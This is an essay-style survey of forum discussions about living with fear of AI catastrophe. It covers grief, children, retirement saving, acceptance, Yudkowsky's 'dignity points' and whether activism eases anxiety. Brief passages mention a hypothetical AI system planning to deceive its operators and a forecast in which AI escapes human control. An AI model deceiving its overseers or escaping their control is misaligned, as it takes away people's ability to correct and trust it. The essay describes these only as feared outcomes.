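# LessWrong threads on coping with the fear of AI catastrophe

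## Who asks, and what they are afraid of

LessWrong is a public discussion forum about reasoning and AI risk, which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Since 2022, some readers who believe that AI will probably kill everyone have asked there how other people live with that belief. They write ordinary posts, short notes of a paragraph or two, and question posts, which show answers separately from general comments. Similar requests appear on the EA Forum, the discussion board of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many people read and write on both forums.

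The threads use specialized terms. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend. A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential disaster, and their timelines are their estimate of how many years remain until AI surpasses humans at most tasks. Both estimates matter, because two thirty-year-olds with a p(doom) of 50% face different prospects if one expects such AI in 2060 and the other in 2029.

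Estimates of p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe, vary widely. *An appeal to people who are smarter than me* (2023), an EA Forum post by a content writer with the username bethhw, cites a median of around 5% in a survey of machine-learning researchers, below 1% among superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests), and above 50% among the most prominent safety experts. She compared this to receiving "diagnoses from about 30 different doctors". The resulting distress can be called doom anxiety, though this is not a clinical diagnosis.

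### What set the requests off

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published "Death with Dignity", a very bleak post, written partly in jest, about how to act if humanity is going to lose. One LessWrong commenter recalled years later that it took about eighteen months for the probable end of humanity to stop feeling raw and become an ordinary fact about the world. Much of what other members wrote in the weeks after the post was advice. *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem* (Scammell and DivineMango, 2022) describes many people posting their own emotional strategies in response, and collects the best on one page.

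In early 2023, new chatbots prompted posts from people with less philosophical worries. When Microsoft's new Bing chatbot began sending users strange and aggressive replies, an EA Forum reader who was stressed and unwell asked for memes because they had run out of their own. One replier urged them to stop reading about AI altogether. Another pointed to a directory of mental health services and added that a chatbot misbehaving openly was less frightening than one that hid its faults, to which the asker replied, "I truly hope so."

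A LessWrong question post from April 2023 is much calmer in tone, but describes a harder problem. The asker could imagine futures ranging from doom within the year to things turning out mostly fine, and thought any settled view would be easier to live with. Someone sure of survival could carry on as usual, someone 99% sure of doom could mourn for a while and then travel with friends, and someone who believed the outcome was open and unknowable until the last moment could work hard. But the asker's estimate and feelings both shifted with each piece of news, as larger language models kept arriving and hobbyists built AutoGPT (a program that lets a language model set its own sub-tasks and pursue them). The asker wanted to know how to keep the two consistent without self-deception. One answer linked to Scammell and DivineMango's page. Another reply, apparently the asker's own, described trying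 to mourn the futures that new evidence had ruled out without giving up on the rest.

bethhw arrived by a different road a few months later. She tried ChatGPT, worried about her job, and took little comfort when her company promised to keep humans in charge of content "for now". So she read up on the subject. The first thing she met was an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the neural-network pioneer who had just left Google, and the second was a podcast with Yudkowsky. She first took the pessimists for a doomsday cult and spent a month looking for the moderate expert consensus that would put them in their place. She did not find one. By the time she posted, she was spending every free second searching for the timelines and p(doom) of anyone who sounded credible. About a dozen people replied. They included sceptics about the risk, people who worked on it, and several who offered to talk in private,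 two of them about work she might do. She thanked them, said they had helped her think, and announced that she was staying.

Events inside AI companies also trigger distress. After OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him in November 2023, the LessWrong post *Navigating emotions in an uncertain & confusing world* invited readers to share what had steadied them. Its author expected more such periods before AGI, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, arrives.

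In 2025 the trigger was *AI 2027*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, written as a month-by-month story in which AI escapes human control within a few years. In *feelings about the end of the world*, a post on the EA Forum, a parent described finishing it in tears. The parent compared living with the forecast to walking over a glass bridge, ignoring the drop most days but looking down now and then.

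Unlike the earlier posts, the short one that appeared on LessWrong in 2026 describes a fear that had come back. Its author had met the arguments years before, had a brief bad spell, and recovered with the help of some "barely-above-subconscious coping mechanisms". Most of these were reasons why language models would never scale up to superintelligence, so they were comforting only as long as that forecast seemed believable. Over a few weeks they had stopped working. The author now had nightmares, felt the possibility of being dead within five years, and expected worse as the models improved. More than ten people answered, including someone who works in psychiatry, volunteers from the protest group PauseAI, and several who had made their peace with dying.

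A handful of threads over four years is too small a sample to show whether such requests are becoming more common. One person who replied in 2026 expected them to become more common.

### Different troubles under one name

People in these threads have different complaints, though they often write as if they all had the same one. Advice that suits one complaint can be useless for another.

Some are afraid of dying. The 2026 poster wondered whether this was how a terminally ill person feels, and an EA Forum member whose timelines had shrunk by about twenty years in a few months made the same comparison. It fits only partly, because a terminally ill patient usually has a doctor who vouches for the diagnosis and relatives who believe it. The EA Forum member acknowledged this, describing a diagnosis that came with uncertainty and relative isolation.

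Parents, and people who had hoped to become parents, often grieve for a child rather than for themselves. *feelings about the end of the world* says the disorientation of rapid change "pales in comparison to the idea that my son might not reach adulthood". A LessWrong question post about whether to have children at all collected nine answers. The asker had always wanted children but now wondered whether their suffering would be the parent's fault, and how anyone could look at a child without mourning its death from the first day. People who wait for the uncertainty to clear before deciding may also find that they can no longer have children.

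Other askers struggle to prepare for the future. bethhw could not bring herself to save money, look for a job she liked, or deal with her mental health, because the benefits would come in a future she half expected not to have. One person who answered the 2026 post had a worse version of the problem, with two bad futures that called for opposite plans. Retraining as a nurse may be wise if AI takes office jobs and leaves people alive, but nursing school is a miserable way to spend the next few years if AI then kills everyone. Someone who takes both possibilities seriously can find a good objection to every plan.

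Helplessness is a separate matter. bethhw doubted that she would solve alignment with school mathematics and the HTML she had taught herself at fifteen, and thought she lacked the standing to warn the public. Some people who can do something say that it eases the fear. But in one of the most fearful posts on the EA Forum, a father of two toddlers wrote of a visceral dread, even though he helped run a start-up working on AI risk and had just seen the US government adopt a policy on nuclear command that he and his allies had spent years pressing for.

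Some people are also isolated in their fear. bethhw could not talk to her family or friends, who found the idea ridiculous, and she admitted that she had raised false alarms before. Therapists may not understand either. On LessWrong, Whestler described two sessions with a therapist who gave "nothing but blank looks", and asked whether therapy had worked for anyone else. Commenters recommended therapists from within the community, a list of psychiatrists compiled by readers of a popular blog, and antidepressants, though another commenter thought antidepressants were premature. The difficulty may have been partly bad luck, since several therapists who looked better to Whestler had no free appointments, but it probably wasn't only that. A common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy is to weigh the evidence for and against a frightening thought. In an interview that Rodriguez (2026) summarised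 for the EA Forum, the psychology writer Spencer Greenberg called this unhelpful for people who have already spent months on the evidence and still think the danger is real.

Whestler felt better during periods of deliberately not thinking about AI risk, although the belief itself had not changed. Another person in the thread pointed out that some people have a high p(doom) and no anxiety or depression at all. These are only a few people's reports about themselves, but they suggest that a person's distress depends on more than their p(doom). How much attention they give the subject seems to matter too.

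### The page of resources

The page by Scammell and DivineMango is the nearest thing the forums have to a standard reply. An answer to the April 2023 question linked to it, and so did someone replying to bethhw. The first edition came out in the same month as "Death with Dignity". The second came out in April 2023, after what its editors called "large capabilities leaps" over the previous year.

One resource is an annotated reading list. Its central part covers essays specifically about facing AI risk, which the editors divide into wellbeing and determination. Each essay has a short summary and usually a quotation. Other parts cover more general advice, on guilt, impostor syndrome, or the fear of looking silly, and list people to turn to. The editors define "being okay" as a decision to go on living while facing the problem directly, "with internal stability and rationality intact". Their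 high ideal is a wellbeing that would survive even if the chance of solving alignment fell to zero.

The editors deliberately included entries that contradict one another. One essay treats AI risk as a reason to work harder, another tells the reader to leave the subject alone and calm the body, and a third argues that the prospects are better than the forum thinks. Scammell and DivineMango say that what is great for one person may be bad for another and ask readers to notice which approach feels promising. That is sensible, but it leaves the choice to someone who may be in a poor state to make it. They also say that the page does not replace professional help and warn that talking about the subject can worsen existing mental health conditions. The warning applies to the page too, since a frightened newcomer who follows the links will read much more about doom.

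### A survey of people who do the work

The best available numbers concern people whose jobs involve these risks. In 2026 Greenberg's team surveyed people working on existential risk, AI, animal welfare and other causes that effective altruists favour. Greenberg presented the results on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question, because some questions were optional and some respondents dropped out. Respondents were typically between 25 and 45 and had spent less than ten years in their field.

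The median respondent picked six psychological challenges from a list. The most common was trouble switching off from work (68%), followed by impostor syndrome (60%), burnout (59%), guilt (56%), and anxiety or worry (54%). Just over half said these problems hurt their effectiveness at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. According to Greenberg, very few seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. An EA Forum post from August 2026 also gave figures for less common complaints: loneliness or isolation (32%), hopelessness or depression (29%), and fear of death (22%). The post used the figures as evidence about AI safety, but acknowledged that respondents were self-selected and that those in AI safety might differ from the rest.

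The larger difference is between these respondents and the people who ask for help on the forums. A survey of people in the field would have left out bethhw. She had no colleagues who shared her worry and no research job to feel like an impostor in, so the loneliness figure for workers is weak evidence of how lonely someone in her position is.

In the comments under the August post, one reader questioned whether work on existential risk is unusually harmful, citing figures on early-career academics collected with the help of a GPT model. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving because of work-related mental health concerns. In a pooled analysis of more than 15,000 doctoral students, 24% had clinically significant symptoms of depression. The commenter argued that AI safety may simply have recreated a familiar workplace, with long hours, rivalry over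 status and uncertain careers, and that its members may prefer to blame the stakes of their work because that explanation flatters them.

Another reader drew the opposite conclusion from the comparison, arguing that academics have poor pay and no job security, whereas AI safety has plenty of money, so similar distress in AI safety would suggest that something about the subject itself is a cause. The first commenter replied that job security in AI safety is largely imaginary. By one estimate, organisations that describe themselves as doing AI safety had about 1,100 full-time staff in 2025. People who run the field's training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026, many of them short or part-time.

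The percentages cannot settle this because they measure different things. Ticking "hopelessness or depression" on a list is a much lower bar than having clinically significant symptoms, and by a clinical standard Greenberg's respondents may well be better off than the doctoral students. The order of the complaints is more informative. The five most common could arise in any ambitious workplace, while fear of death, which is closest to what people describe on LessWrong, is the least common of those reported. So the sceptical commenter looks at least half right about people employed in the field. The argument applies much less to the LessWrong poster of 2026, who wrote about nightmares and language models and never mentioned a job.

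## Advice to accept the risk and go on living normally

In much of the best-known advice, people describe how they carry on with daily life, and they don't try to lower anyone's p(doom). Most of them expect a catastrophe themselves.

### Changing what counts as success

Duncan Sabien's *A Way To Be Okay* (2023) draws on advice he often gives middle-school students, that it is a bad idea to put your victory conditions inside someone else's head. For example, a child who can feel settled only after a parent admits to having been unfair depends on an admission that may never come. Sabien says many people don't realise they can choose a different condition.

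Sabien applies this to extinction using a somewhat obscure psychological theory, which holds that people are all right only if they have a plan and expect it to work. Without one they get depressed, search frantically for another, or deceive themselves. A plan that requires being alive in thirty years seems unlikely to work to anyone who expects AI to kill them. So his plan is to do the best he can with what he has, which he can carry out whatever happens. He thinks it frighteningly likely that he will die before his child's twelfth birthday, and that nothing he tries will prevent it. He has grieved over this but doesn't feel broken by it.

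Deciding that trying hard counts as winning can look suspiciously convenient if you wanted humanity to survive. Logan Strohl raised a similar worry in the comments, and Sabien added a postscript conceding that he had been wrong on one point and that people should be ready for "infinite resignation", Kierkegaard's term for giving up hope of getting what you love while continuing to love it. This answers much of the objection, because Sabien still wants humanity to survive but no longer judges himself by whether it does. Yudkowsky's dignity points are similar, in that an action earns them for any small increase in the odds of survival.

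I worry more about the word "best", because guilt was a common complaint among the people Greenberg surveyed, and a guilty person can always think of something else they might have done. Sabien answers that you lost nothing by not going beyond your real limit, because you never could have. That is true, but it is hard to know where the limit was.

Sabien wrote his essay alongside Gretta Duleba, who helps people with relationship problems and has three children. Her companion essay, "Another Way to Be Okay", separates what people can control from what they can't, and puts most of the danger from AI in the second group. She recommends deliberately grieving for the things people can't control by spending some time feeling the loss, putting it aside, and coming back to it later. She also notes that foreboding is mostly about months and years, and that even a terrible year has good hours in it.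 Unlike Sabien, she doesn't ask readers to make any particular effort to reduce the danger, and gives them permission to work on something unrelated. One reader agreed with her about the present moment but was still not okay, and envied his wife, who as far as he knew had never heard of any of this.

### Accepting the feeling but not the outcome

The LessWrong member Ruby is stricter about which kinds of relief are acceptable. In *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* (2025), Ruby compares facing doom to having a loved one who is terminally ill, with a small, uncertain number of years left, except that everyone has the illness. It has no known treatment, though someone might still invent one. Ruby had also expected technology to let people live for thousands of years, so is mourning the loss of much more than a few decades.

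Ruby mainly advises accepting the feeling while continuing to reject the situation. Ruby argues that almost any emotion is tolerable and that struggling against it makes it worse, so a person can feel dread and still enjoy a meal or an afternoon with their child. In Ruby's view, it is legitimate to feel better by correcting a false belief or changing the world, but not by believing something false or filling the day with distractions to avoid thinking about what is true.

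Ruby describes this as a personal take on acceptance and commitment therapy and related treatments, which teach people to make room for painful feelings while acting on their values. Its clear advantage over the evidence-weighing exercise that Greenberg criticised is that people can start without settling how likely doom is. But Ruby never found a resource that explains the method in quite this way, so even a good trial of the standard therapy, in people with cancer for example, would be only indirect evidence for Ruby's version. Someone alone with an essay also lacks a therapist, who could notice when acceptance has turned into brooding.

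One commenter thought that Ruby's resolve to keep looking at doom sounded like obsessive-compulsive disorder. The commenter said the standard treatment is exposure and response prevention, in which people face what they fear without performing their usual rituals. Ruby recommends the same treatment to readers who can think of nothing else, but would expose them to the painful feelings of doom, whereas the commenter suggested that Ruby spend one to five minutes entertaining the idea that p(doom) is close to zero. Either exposure might suit someone, depending on what that person is avoiding, which is a good reason to let a clinician choose. Suicidal thoughts are a much stronger reason to get professional help, which people in these threads often recommend to anyone in serious distress.

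Journalists and readers often ask Yudkowsky how he copes. In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (2025), he gives three answers and predicts that they won't help. First, he considers it a cliché to go mad because the world is ending, and he refuses to write himself as that character. Second, he thinks the story is about the world and not about him, so he pays little attention to his own feelings. Third, he just decides to stay sane. He compares this to getting out of bed by picturing himself getting up in a few seconds and letting the picture turn into movement. Similarly, he refuses to picture himself falling apart, because he thinks some people fall apart partly because they expect to.

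He doubts that other people can copy this. He began at about age nine, has practised some of the steps until he hardly notices them, and suspects that most readers won't recognise the mental process he describes. He also makes an exception for problems with a chemical cause, where medication may work faster than clearer thinking.

His advice may also not transfer because it is aimed at people who behave stupidly or dramatically, while most of those who ask for help on the forums are sleeping badly and can't make plans. One commenter had no intention of going insane but was "pretty anxious about everyone dying", and found nothing in the post that seemed directly helpful with that.

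### How far the comparison with ordinary death holds

Under the same post, Kaj Sotala commented that people whose sense of meaning depends on leaving a mark on a lasting world may not know how to respond sanely to its end, and that willpower doesn't solve this problem. One reply suggested starting with the plan "Stay still, die quietly", which is at least better than going crazy, and replacing it when a better one turns up.

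Others argue that the uncertainty is not new. Ozy Brennan, in *Ozy in Asterisk on coping with AI doom*, quotes from interviews with people who expect superintelligence soon and are calm about it. One of them, Matthew Gray, has multiple sclerosis. He counts ageing, his illness and AI as terminal conditions, and worries little about the first two because he expects AI to kill him sooner. Brennan objected that getting only five more years would be a nasty surprise when an actuarial table predicted 47. The interviewees thought this naive, because Brennan could always have died early in a car accident or of cancer and so had been living with the uncertainty all along.

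The advice to accept the risk and live normally is reasonable for someone who mainly fears their own death, but much weaker for someone who cares about what happens afterwards. A commenter on Brennan's post took comfort in the idea that people would remember their work, but if an AI destroyed everything, no one would be left to remember it.

In *Impending AGI doesn't make everything else unimportant* (2023), the psychotherapist Igor Ivanov, whose clients include people working on AI safety, recalls supporting people with terminal cancer. Some of them found a surprising amount of meaning in their last months. They made sure that their families would have good lives and remember them with a smile, and they helped other patients. Providing for a family and being remembered depend on having survivors, which an AI catastrophe might not leave, but people who fear one can still ease the suffering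 of those alive now. Ivanov doesn't say how many clients he saw or how many found no such meaning, so his recollection can't show how often this happens.

One person who replied to Ivanov had terminal cancer and had believed in AI doom for much longer, but had not become depressed over either, perhaps because of a roughly existentialist outlook.

Acceptance can also lead people to give up. The person who answered the 2026 post with a dilemma about nursing school wrote that people without billions or extraordinary influence can do nothing, so "It's better to detach." Ruby disagrees, guessing that there is a 3% or 5% chance that things go well and wanting to be able to use any luck that comes. Johannes Mayer, whose essay Ruby discusses in *A collection of approaches to confronting doom, and my thoughts on them* (2025), reports being at peace while working hard against a doom he believed he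 could not prevent. Acceptance and effort can therefore go together. But Sabien, Ruby and Mayer all strongly wanted to fight the danger, so their calm is weak evidence of how acceptance affects someone less committed. If someone really couldn't have helped, detaching may make very little difference to the world.

### Keeping an ordinary life going

Someone can accept their dread and still not know whether ordinary habits, such as running, are worth keeping. Ivanov illustrates this with Alex, a researcher at an anti-ageing start-up who decides that AI will either kill everyone or cure ageing without him. Alex quits his job, stops running and no longer hears the educational podcasts he used to play on his runs. One evening he wonders whether there is any point in flossing. He grows more and more depressed. Ivanov suggests that Alex could recover and find meaning again by making up with his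 brother and volunteering with homeless people. This example is a recommendation rather than evidence that the approach works.

The fullest case for carrying on is Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023). Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks AI is very likely to destroy everything of value if anyone builds a superhuman system soon. He still believes that normal life is worth living. He argues that a normal future might still come, because AI progress could stall or regulation could hold it back. If you haven't prepared for that future, knowing this will be stressful long before you face the consequences. Your lack of preparation will also worry the people who love you and put off potential employers. And you will find it harder to admit that your forecast was wrong, because you would have to face what you gave up because of it.

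His other main argument is that living as if there were no tomorrow is enjoyable for a day or perhaps a month, then begins to feel empty. He bases this on his own expectations about human nature and allows that people differ. Even people with very short timelines usually expect several more years, which is long enough to face the consequences of debt and neglected friendships. He would do the most important things on a bucket list early and put somewhat more weight on fun, but he wouldn't go much further. Duleba gives pleasure more weight, recommending an even mix of work and play from now on.

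Many people who give this advice quote C. S. Lewis, who wrote in 1948 about living with the atomic bomb. If the bomb was coming, Lewis said, it should find people working, reading or bathing the children, "not huddled together like frightened sheep and thinking about bombs". Ruby likes the passage but not the rest of the essay. Lewis treated the bomb as something ordinary people could do nothing about, whereas Ruby thinks citizens of a democracy can at least lobby their governments about AI. Lewis also consoled readers by saying they were going to die anyway, which doesn't comfort someone who minds losing decades of life.

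After Hiroshima, the physicist Richard Feynman, whom Ivanov quotes, reacted in the way Lewis warned against. He saw people building bridges in New York and thought they were crazy, because the work seemed useless. Almost forty years later he was glad they had gone ahead. The story is encouraging, but Feynman could tell it only because the world had survived. Better evidence for living normally is that people with opposite forecasts recommend it. In *You will be OK*, Boaz Barak of OpenAI expects AI to improve most people's lives enormously, and he advises young LessWrong readers to look after their health and not panic.

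Brennan's article calls AI doom a "cozy catastrophe", at least for people with enough slack to worry about it, and quotes Duleba on enjoying hot showers. The blog post *the cozy catastrophists of cosplay doomerism* treats the article as close to parody. The mockery is partly fair, since the advice is easiest to follow for people who already have a comfortable life, but that doesn't make it bad advice for them.

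### Saving for retirement

Retirement saving is a good test of this advice because the money is useless if everyone dies. Suppose a 35-year-old has $10,000 to spare and sees a 50% chance that AI kills everyone, a 25% chance of a future so rich that private savings don't matter, and a 25% chance that old age costs money much as it does now. At a return of 5% a year above inflation, the $10,000 grows to about $43,000 by age 65. With a 25% chance of being needed, that money has an expected value of about $10,800, so saving is slightly better than spending if a dollar is as useful at 65 as at 35.

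Someone who saves and then dies with everyone else has missed out on $10,000 worth of holidays, while someone who spends the money and lives to be old is short by $43,000 at an age when it is hard to earn it back. For a person with few other savings, a dollar at 65 might well be worth twice as much as a dollar now, in which case saving is the better choice if the chance of a normal future is above about 12%. With a p(doom) of 90% and the rest split as before, that chance falls to 5%, and a dollar would have to be nearly five times as useful in old age for saving to make sense. So p(doom) has to be very high before a person with no other savings should stop saving.

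Money in American retirement accounts is also easier to withdraw than people think. Mowshowitz notes that emptying an account early takes about a week and costs a 10% penalty plus income tax, and that the tax advantages can outweigh the penalty after a few years. Jeff Kaufman, a long-standing effective altruist, adds in *Retirement Accounts and Short Timelines* (2024) that savers can often withdraw their own contributions without a penalty, and that the accounts offer some protection in bankruptcy.

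Two years later Kaufman changed his mind about what his own family should do. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), an EA Forum post, he put the chance that the world would have changed substantially by 2028 at about 55%: 10% for disaster, 10% for a very good outcome, and 35% for something weird in between. He concluded that he and his wife should stop paying into their retirement accounts and donate the money. They would still have about $1 million after paying off their house, as well as rent from tenants. One reader with far smaller savings felt slightly anxious after reading the post and wondered about making a more solid retirement plan instead.

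In *What does it do to your daily life to believe all of this?*, Nate Soares and Yudkowsky say that they don't pay into retirement accounts either, but that this isn't very informative because they could retire tomorrow and be fine. The calculation above gives the same result for anyone in their position. If an extra dollar in old age is worth only a fifth of a dollar now, saving it isn't worthwhile even when a normal future is certain. Sharing their p(doom) is therefore not enough reason for people with modest savings to copy them.

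Some people on the EA Forum argue in *how much money should we be saving for retirement* that short timelines are a reason to save more, because stock prices don't yet reflect how soon powerful AI will arrive. The discussion also includes an argument for saving less that is unrelated to AI: the person you will be in thirty years is so loosely connected to you that saving for them is like saving for a stranger.

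Sceptics sometimes ask why people who expect doom don't take out huge loans they will never have to repay. Soares and Yudkowsky reply that no bank would lend on those terms and that they won't lie to get the money. Mowshowitz adds that a loan due in 2033 helps only if you are sure that doom will come before then. Otherwise you have to keep enough money to repay it, so you gain very little.

### Having children

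Mowshowitz tells nearly everyone who wants children to have them. He argues that children make the world better even if it then ends, and says he would rather exist for a while than never exist. One parent on LessWrong asked her older children about this, and they said they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer.

Her argument assumes that the children's lives will be reasonably happy and that the worst outcome is an early death. She admits that she hasn't properly thought through futures worse than death, and advises undecided readers to think about them more. Another commenter objected that a child can't consent to any of this, though that applies to every birth.

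Parents also face grief of their own. Ruby, who became a parent in 2024, can't promise that the child will reach adolescence and finds that this makes the expectation of doom worse. Mowshowitz would answer his children's questions honestly but sees no use in stressing to them that they may not grow up.

### Reading less about it

The simplest advice is to stop reading about AI risk. The reader who envied his wife decided to leave LessWrong, and suggested that anyone who wasn't going to solve alignment should consider doing the same.

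Ruby objects that never thinking about doom is little different from not believing in it, and thinks most of humanity already pays far too little attention to the danger. But Ruby is more lenient about breaks. Sarah, a writer, can stand to think about short timelines for only minutes or hours before returning to a slower everyday world. Commenting on this, Ruby proposes asking whether a person is putting the feelings aside for a while or trying to avoid them all the time.

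It also helps to ask what the reading is for. Someone choosing a career or deciding whether to have a child may need to know what informed people expect, and putting off the subject for years would be avoidance. Once they have decided, another podcast is unlikely to change anything. bethhw got very little information from her constant searching, and Whestler's experience of taking breaks suggests that people can read less without deceiving themselves.

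The anxious commenter on Yudkowsky's post had been sleeping badly while reading *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, at bedtime. He didn't make the connection until his girlfriend suggested that the book might be the cause. He stopped reading it and slept fine again. When someone asked whether he had switched to reading it during the day, he admitted he hadn't, although he was still doing research related to AI safety.

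## Advice to work on the problem

Some people who expect a catastrophe still want to make it less likely, and have to keep working even though nothing they do seems likely to be enough. Yudkowsky wrote "Death with Dignity" for them. He said that humanity was not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard. He put its chance of survival at "0%" and added that doubling it would still leave 0%. He imagined researchers at an AI company finding signs that their system was planning to deceive its operators. Managers would ask what to do, nobody would know, and the project would continue because rival companies were close behind.

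The post came out on April Fool's Day and ends with Yudkowsky assuring a relieved questioner that it was all a joke, so many readers didn't know how seriously to take it. A colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, then posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares endorsed. The colleague explained that only the title and the assurance at the end were jokes. Yudkowsky did expect humanity to fail, although he didn't mean the zero literally. MIRI had not given up, and it did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. In a survey the year before, five of its researchers had put the probability of disaster at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%.

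*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a LessWrong summary, explains why someone would make dignity their goal. People who see no plan with a decent chance of working often do nothing, and there are three ways to avoid this. They can change their psychology so that low odds don't discourage them, which would be ideal but is very hard. They can persuade themselves that some plan will probably work, but one false belief tends to lead to others and to silly decisions. Or they can change their goal from saving humanity to improving its odds. Yudkowsky recommends the third, because people can improve the odds even when the odds are terrible. His goal is more demanding than Sabien's, since someone can do their best and still earn no dignity points.

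### What a dignity point measures

If the probability of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log odds are the logarithm of the odds, measured in bits if the base is 2. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) explains that this scale stretches out probabilities near zero and one. Raising the chance of survival from 1% to 2% adds about 1.01 bits, while raising it from 50% to 51% adds only about 0.06. Both changes save humanity in one extra case out of a hundred, so they are equally valuable to someone who just wants humanity to survive. The log scale makes progress visible when the odds are very low.

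Measuring progress in log odds also lets optimists and pessimists agree on how much has been made. One commenter imagined two people swimming west after a plane crash at sea. One thinks the shore is just over the horizon and the other thinks it is a thousand miles away, but they can agree on how far they have swum. Another commenter, who put the risk of doom at 20%, imagined a research breakthrough that would halve that estimate but only lower Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. The first change is ten percentage points and the second is one, but in log odds they are nearly equal, at 1.17 and 1.01 bits.

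Counting in bits can change what people decide as well as how they feel. In an invented example, humanity has a 1% chance of survival, and someone proposes a plan that is equally likely to raise it to 2.5% or cut it to 0.1%. With the plan, the average chance of survival would be 1.3%, so a person who only wants humanity to survive should go ahead. But success would add about 1.3 bits and failure would subtract about 3.3, an average loss of one bit, so someone collecting dignity points should refuse.

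Soon after the post appeared, a commenter pointed out this kind of inconsistency and added that it can make ignorance look attractive. Someone might put the chance of survival at 1.3% because it could equally well be 0.1% or 2.5%. Finding out which would lower their log odds by about 1.4 bits on average, which is a problem for a post that tells people to face reality. Yudkowsky replied that log odds are a guide for the short term. A sensible gambler stakes only part of their money because they expect more chances to bet, but in the long term, he said, you play for the actual probability.

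This justifies refusing the bold plan only for people who expect enormous progress later. If later work multiplies the odds of survival by ten, humanity has a 9.2% chance without the plan and an average of 10.7% with it, so the gamble was worth taking. If later work multiplies the odds by a thousand, the chance is 91% without the plan and averages 73% with it. Yudkowsky did not expect that much progress.

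Yudkowsky argues against desperate acts because he thinks they usually lower the chance of survival, and he wrote that he would not give up his ethics only to fail. People who assume a scheme will work because everyone dies otherwise tend to reason the same way about the next unwelcome fact. After five independent assumptions with a 20% chance each, they are planning for a world that has about one chance in 3,000 of existing. They also overrate their schemes, draw resources away from sounder work, and give others good reason not to trust them.

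### Other ways to stay motivated

In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted the goal of raising the log odds but found the slogan "die with dignity" depressing. When he searched for the phrase online, the first results were about terminally ill people ending their lives. He preferred "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly can work out which cards, called outs, would still let them win, and plan for one to turn up. Ladish thought this was the same strategy as Yudkowsky's and differed only in mood, because it keeps people's attention on winning.

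Several commenters on Ladish's essay objected that card players know what is in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive AI. Someone who plans around the only out they can think of may ruin others they never noticed. Ladish agreed that finding outs is hard and said he didn't currently know of any, so he was working on things an out might need. He was confident that his framing helped him, but much less confident that it would help people in general.

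One commenter argued that the word "dignity" is useful because it can help people choose between plans. Even when two plans both seem to leave humanity with no chance, one may seem clearly more dignified. This works only if people's sense of what is dignified matches what helps, and nobody in the discussion gave evidence that it does.

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued in the same month against tying your mood to the odds at all. Ladish had come to a similar view, and wrote that he had detached his "grimometer", an imaginary gauge that makes people feel as grim as they think the world is. The case for this is fairly strong, because someone with a p(doom) of 90% who felt terrible in proportion would be in poor shape to help, and might have to feel that way for years. Detaching your mood from the odds also doesn't require any false beliefs. But an aspiring rationalist may feel that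 being cheerful about a disaster is a kind of denial. Another commenter thought people could take either approach too far.

### How readers reacted

Readers reacted to "Death with Dignity" in opposite ways. One replied defiantly that they wouldn't fight nearly as hard for dignity as for the future they actually wanted. A computer science student at MIT reported that the post had persuaded them and one of their two friends not to work on alignment. Another reader, who had been leaving the problem to experts, decided to try to solve it. One person said they were going drinking, and another felt calmer. Someone sent the post to their elderly father, who didn't know why anyone worried about AI. He replied that no one gets out alive and that they should pray, which somehow helped the reader.

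Yudkowsky's pessimism also affected people who were already involved. Ladish had just spoken to a leading alignment researcher who had lost motivation because Yudkowsky kept saying that every plan would fail. A commenter on *a dialogue with myself concerning eliezer yudkowsky* had been "paralyzed by the fear" after reading Yudkowsky's work and had posted a question asking what to do.

It's impossible to tell from comments how common each reaction was, because people with strong feelings are more likely to comment. But several readers were badly upset, which is reason enough not to send the post to someone who is already panicking.

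### Whether taking action relieves anxiety

One of the PauseAI volunteers who answered the 2026 poster gave a more personal reason to get involved, saying that taking action relieves anxiety. This is plausible, because volunteers have something definite to do and meet people who share their fear. Such company would have helped bethhw, whose family and friends found the fear ridiculous. But people who feel worse after volunteering probably stop, and so don't answer later posts. The father of two toddlers, who helped run a start-up on AI risk, still felt dread even after a political success.

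The closest evidence comes from research on other causes, such as a survey of 284 students aged 18 to 35 that the psychologist Sarah Schwartz and colleagues published in 2022. It measured climate anxiety, symptoms of depression and anxiety, and what the students did about climate change. Students whose climate anxiety disrupted their thinking and emotions tended to have more symptoms of depression. This link was weaker among those who took collective action, such as joining a campaign, but individual action, such as saving energy at home, made no significant difference to it.

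That result fits the volunteer's advice, but Schwartz and colleagues surveyed the students only once, so they couldn't tell whether activism helped or depression kept some students from going to meetings. A 2009 experiment by Malte Klar and Tim Kasser is better evidence about cause. They had 296 students do a brief piece of activism, a similar task with no political content, or neither. Well-being differed little between the groups, although the activists felt more energetic than the students who did the other task. The experiment tested only a brief task on ordinary students, so it can't show what months of campaigning would do for someone who has nightmares about extinction.

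An anxious person could reasonably go to one meeting and see how they feel, but they shouldn't treat volunteering as a substitute for therapy.

### People with no obvious way to help

Ruby published *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* on 13 April 2022, twelve days after Yudkowsky's post. A layperson replied that they had read LessWrong for a long time and could explain some of the technical problems, but couldn't judge which experts to believe. They said the prevailing advice, as they understood it, was to quit their job and borrow money for an advanced degree in machine learning.

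Other commenters told the person not to take out loans. They recommended grants for people who want to learn the subject, free career advice from 80,000 Hours, and jobs in operations, policy or local organising that don't need such a degree. One added that most of Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on detailed knowledge of machine learning. The advice was useful, but it was mostly about how to join the field and only partly helped the person decide whether the alarm was justified. Another reader also found this hard to judge, and suspected that the right blogs could make them feel equally strongly about hyperinflation or animal suffering.

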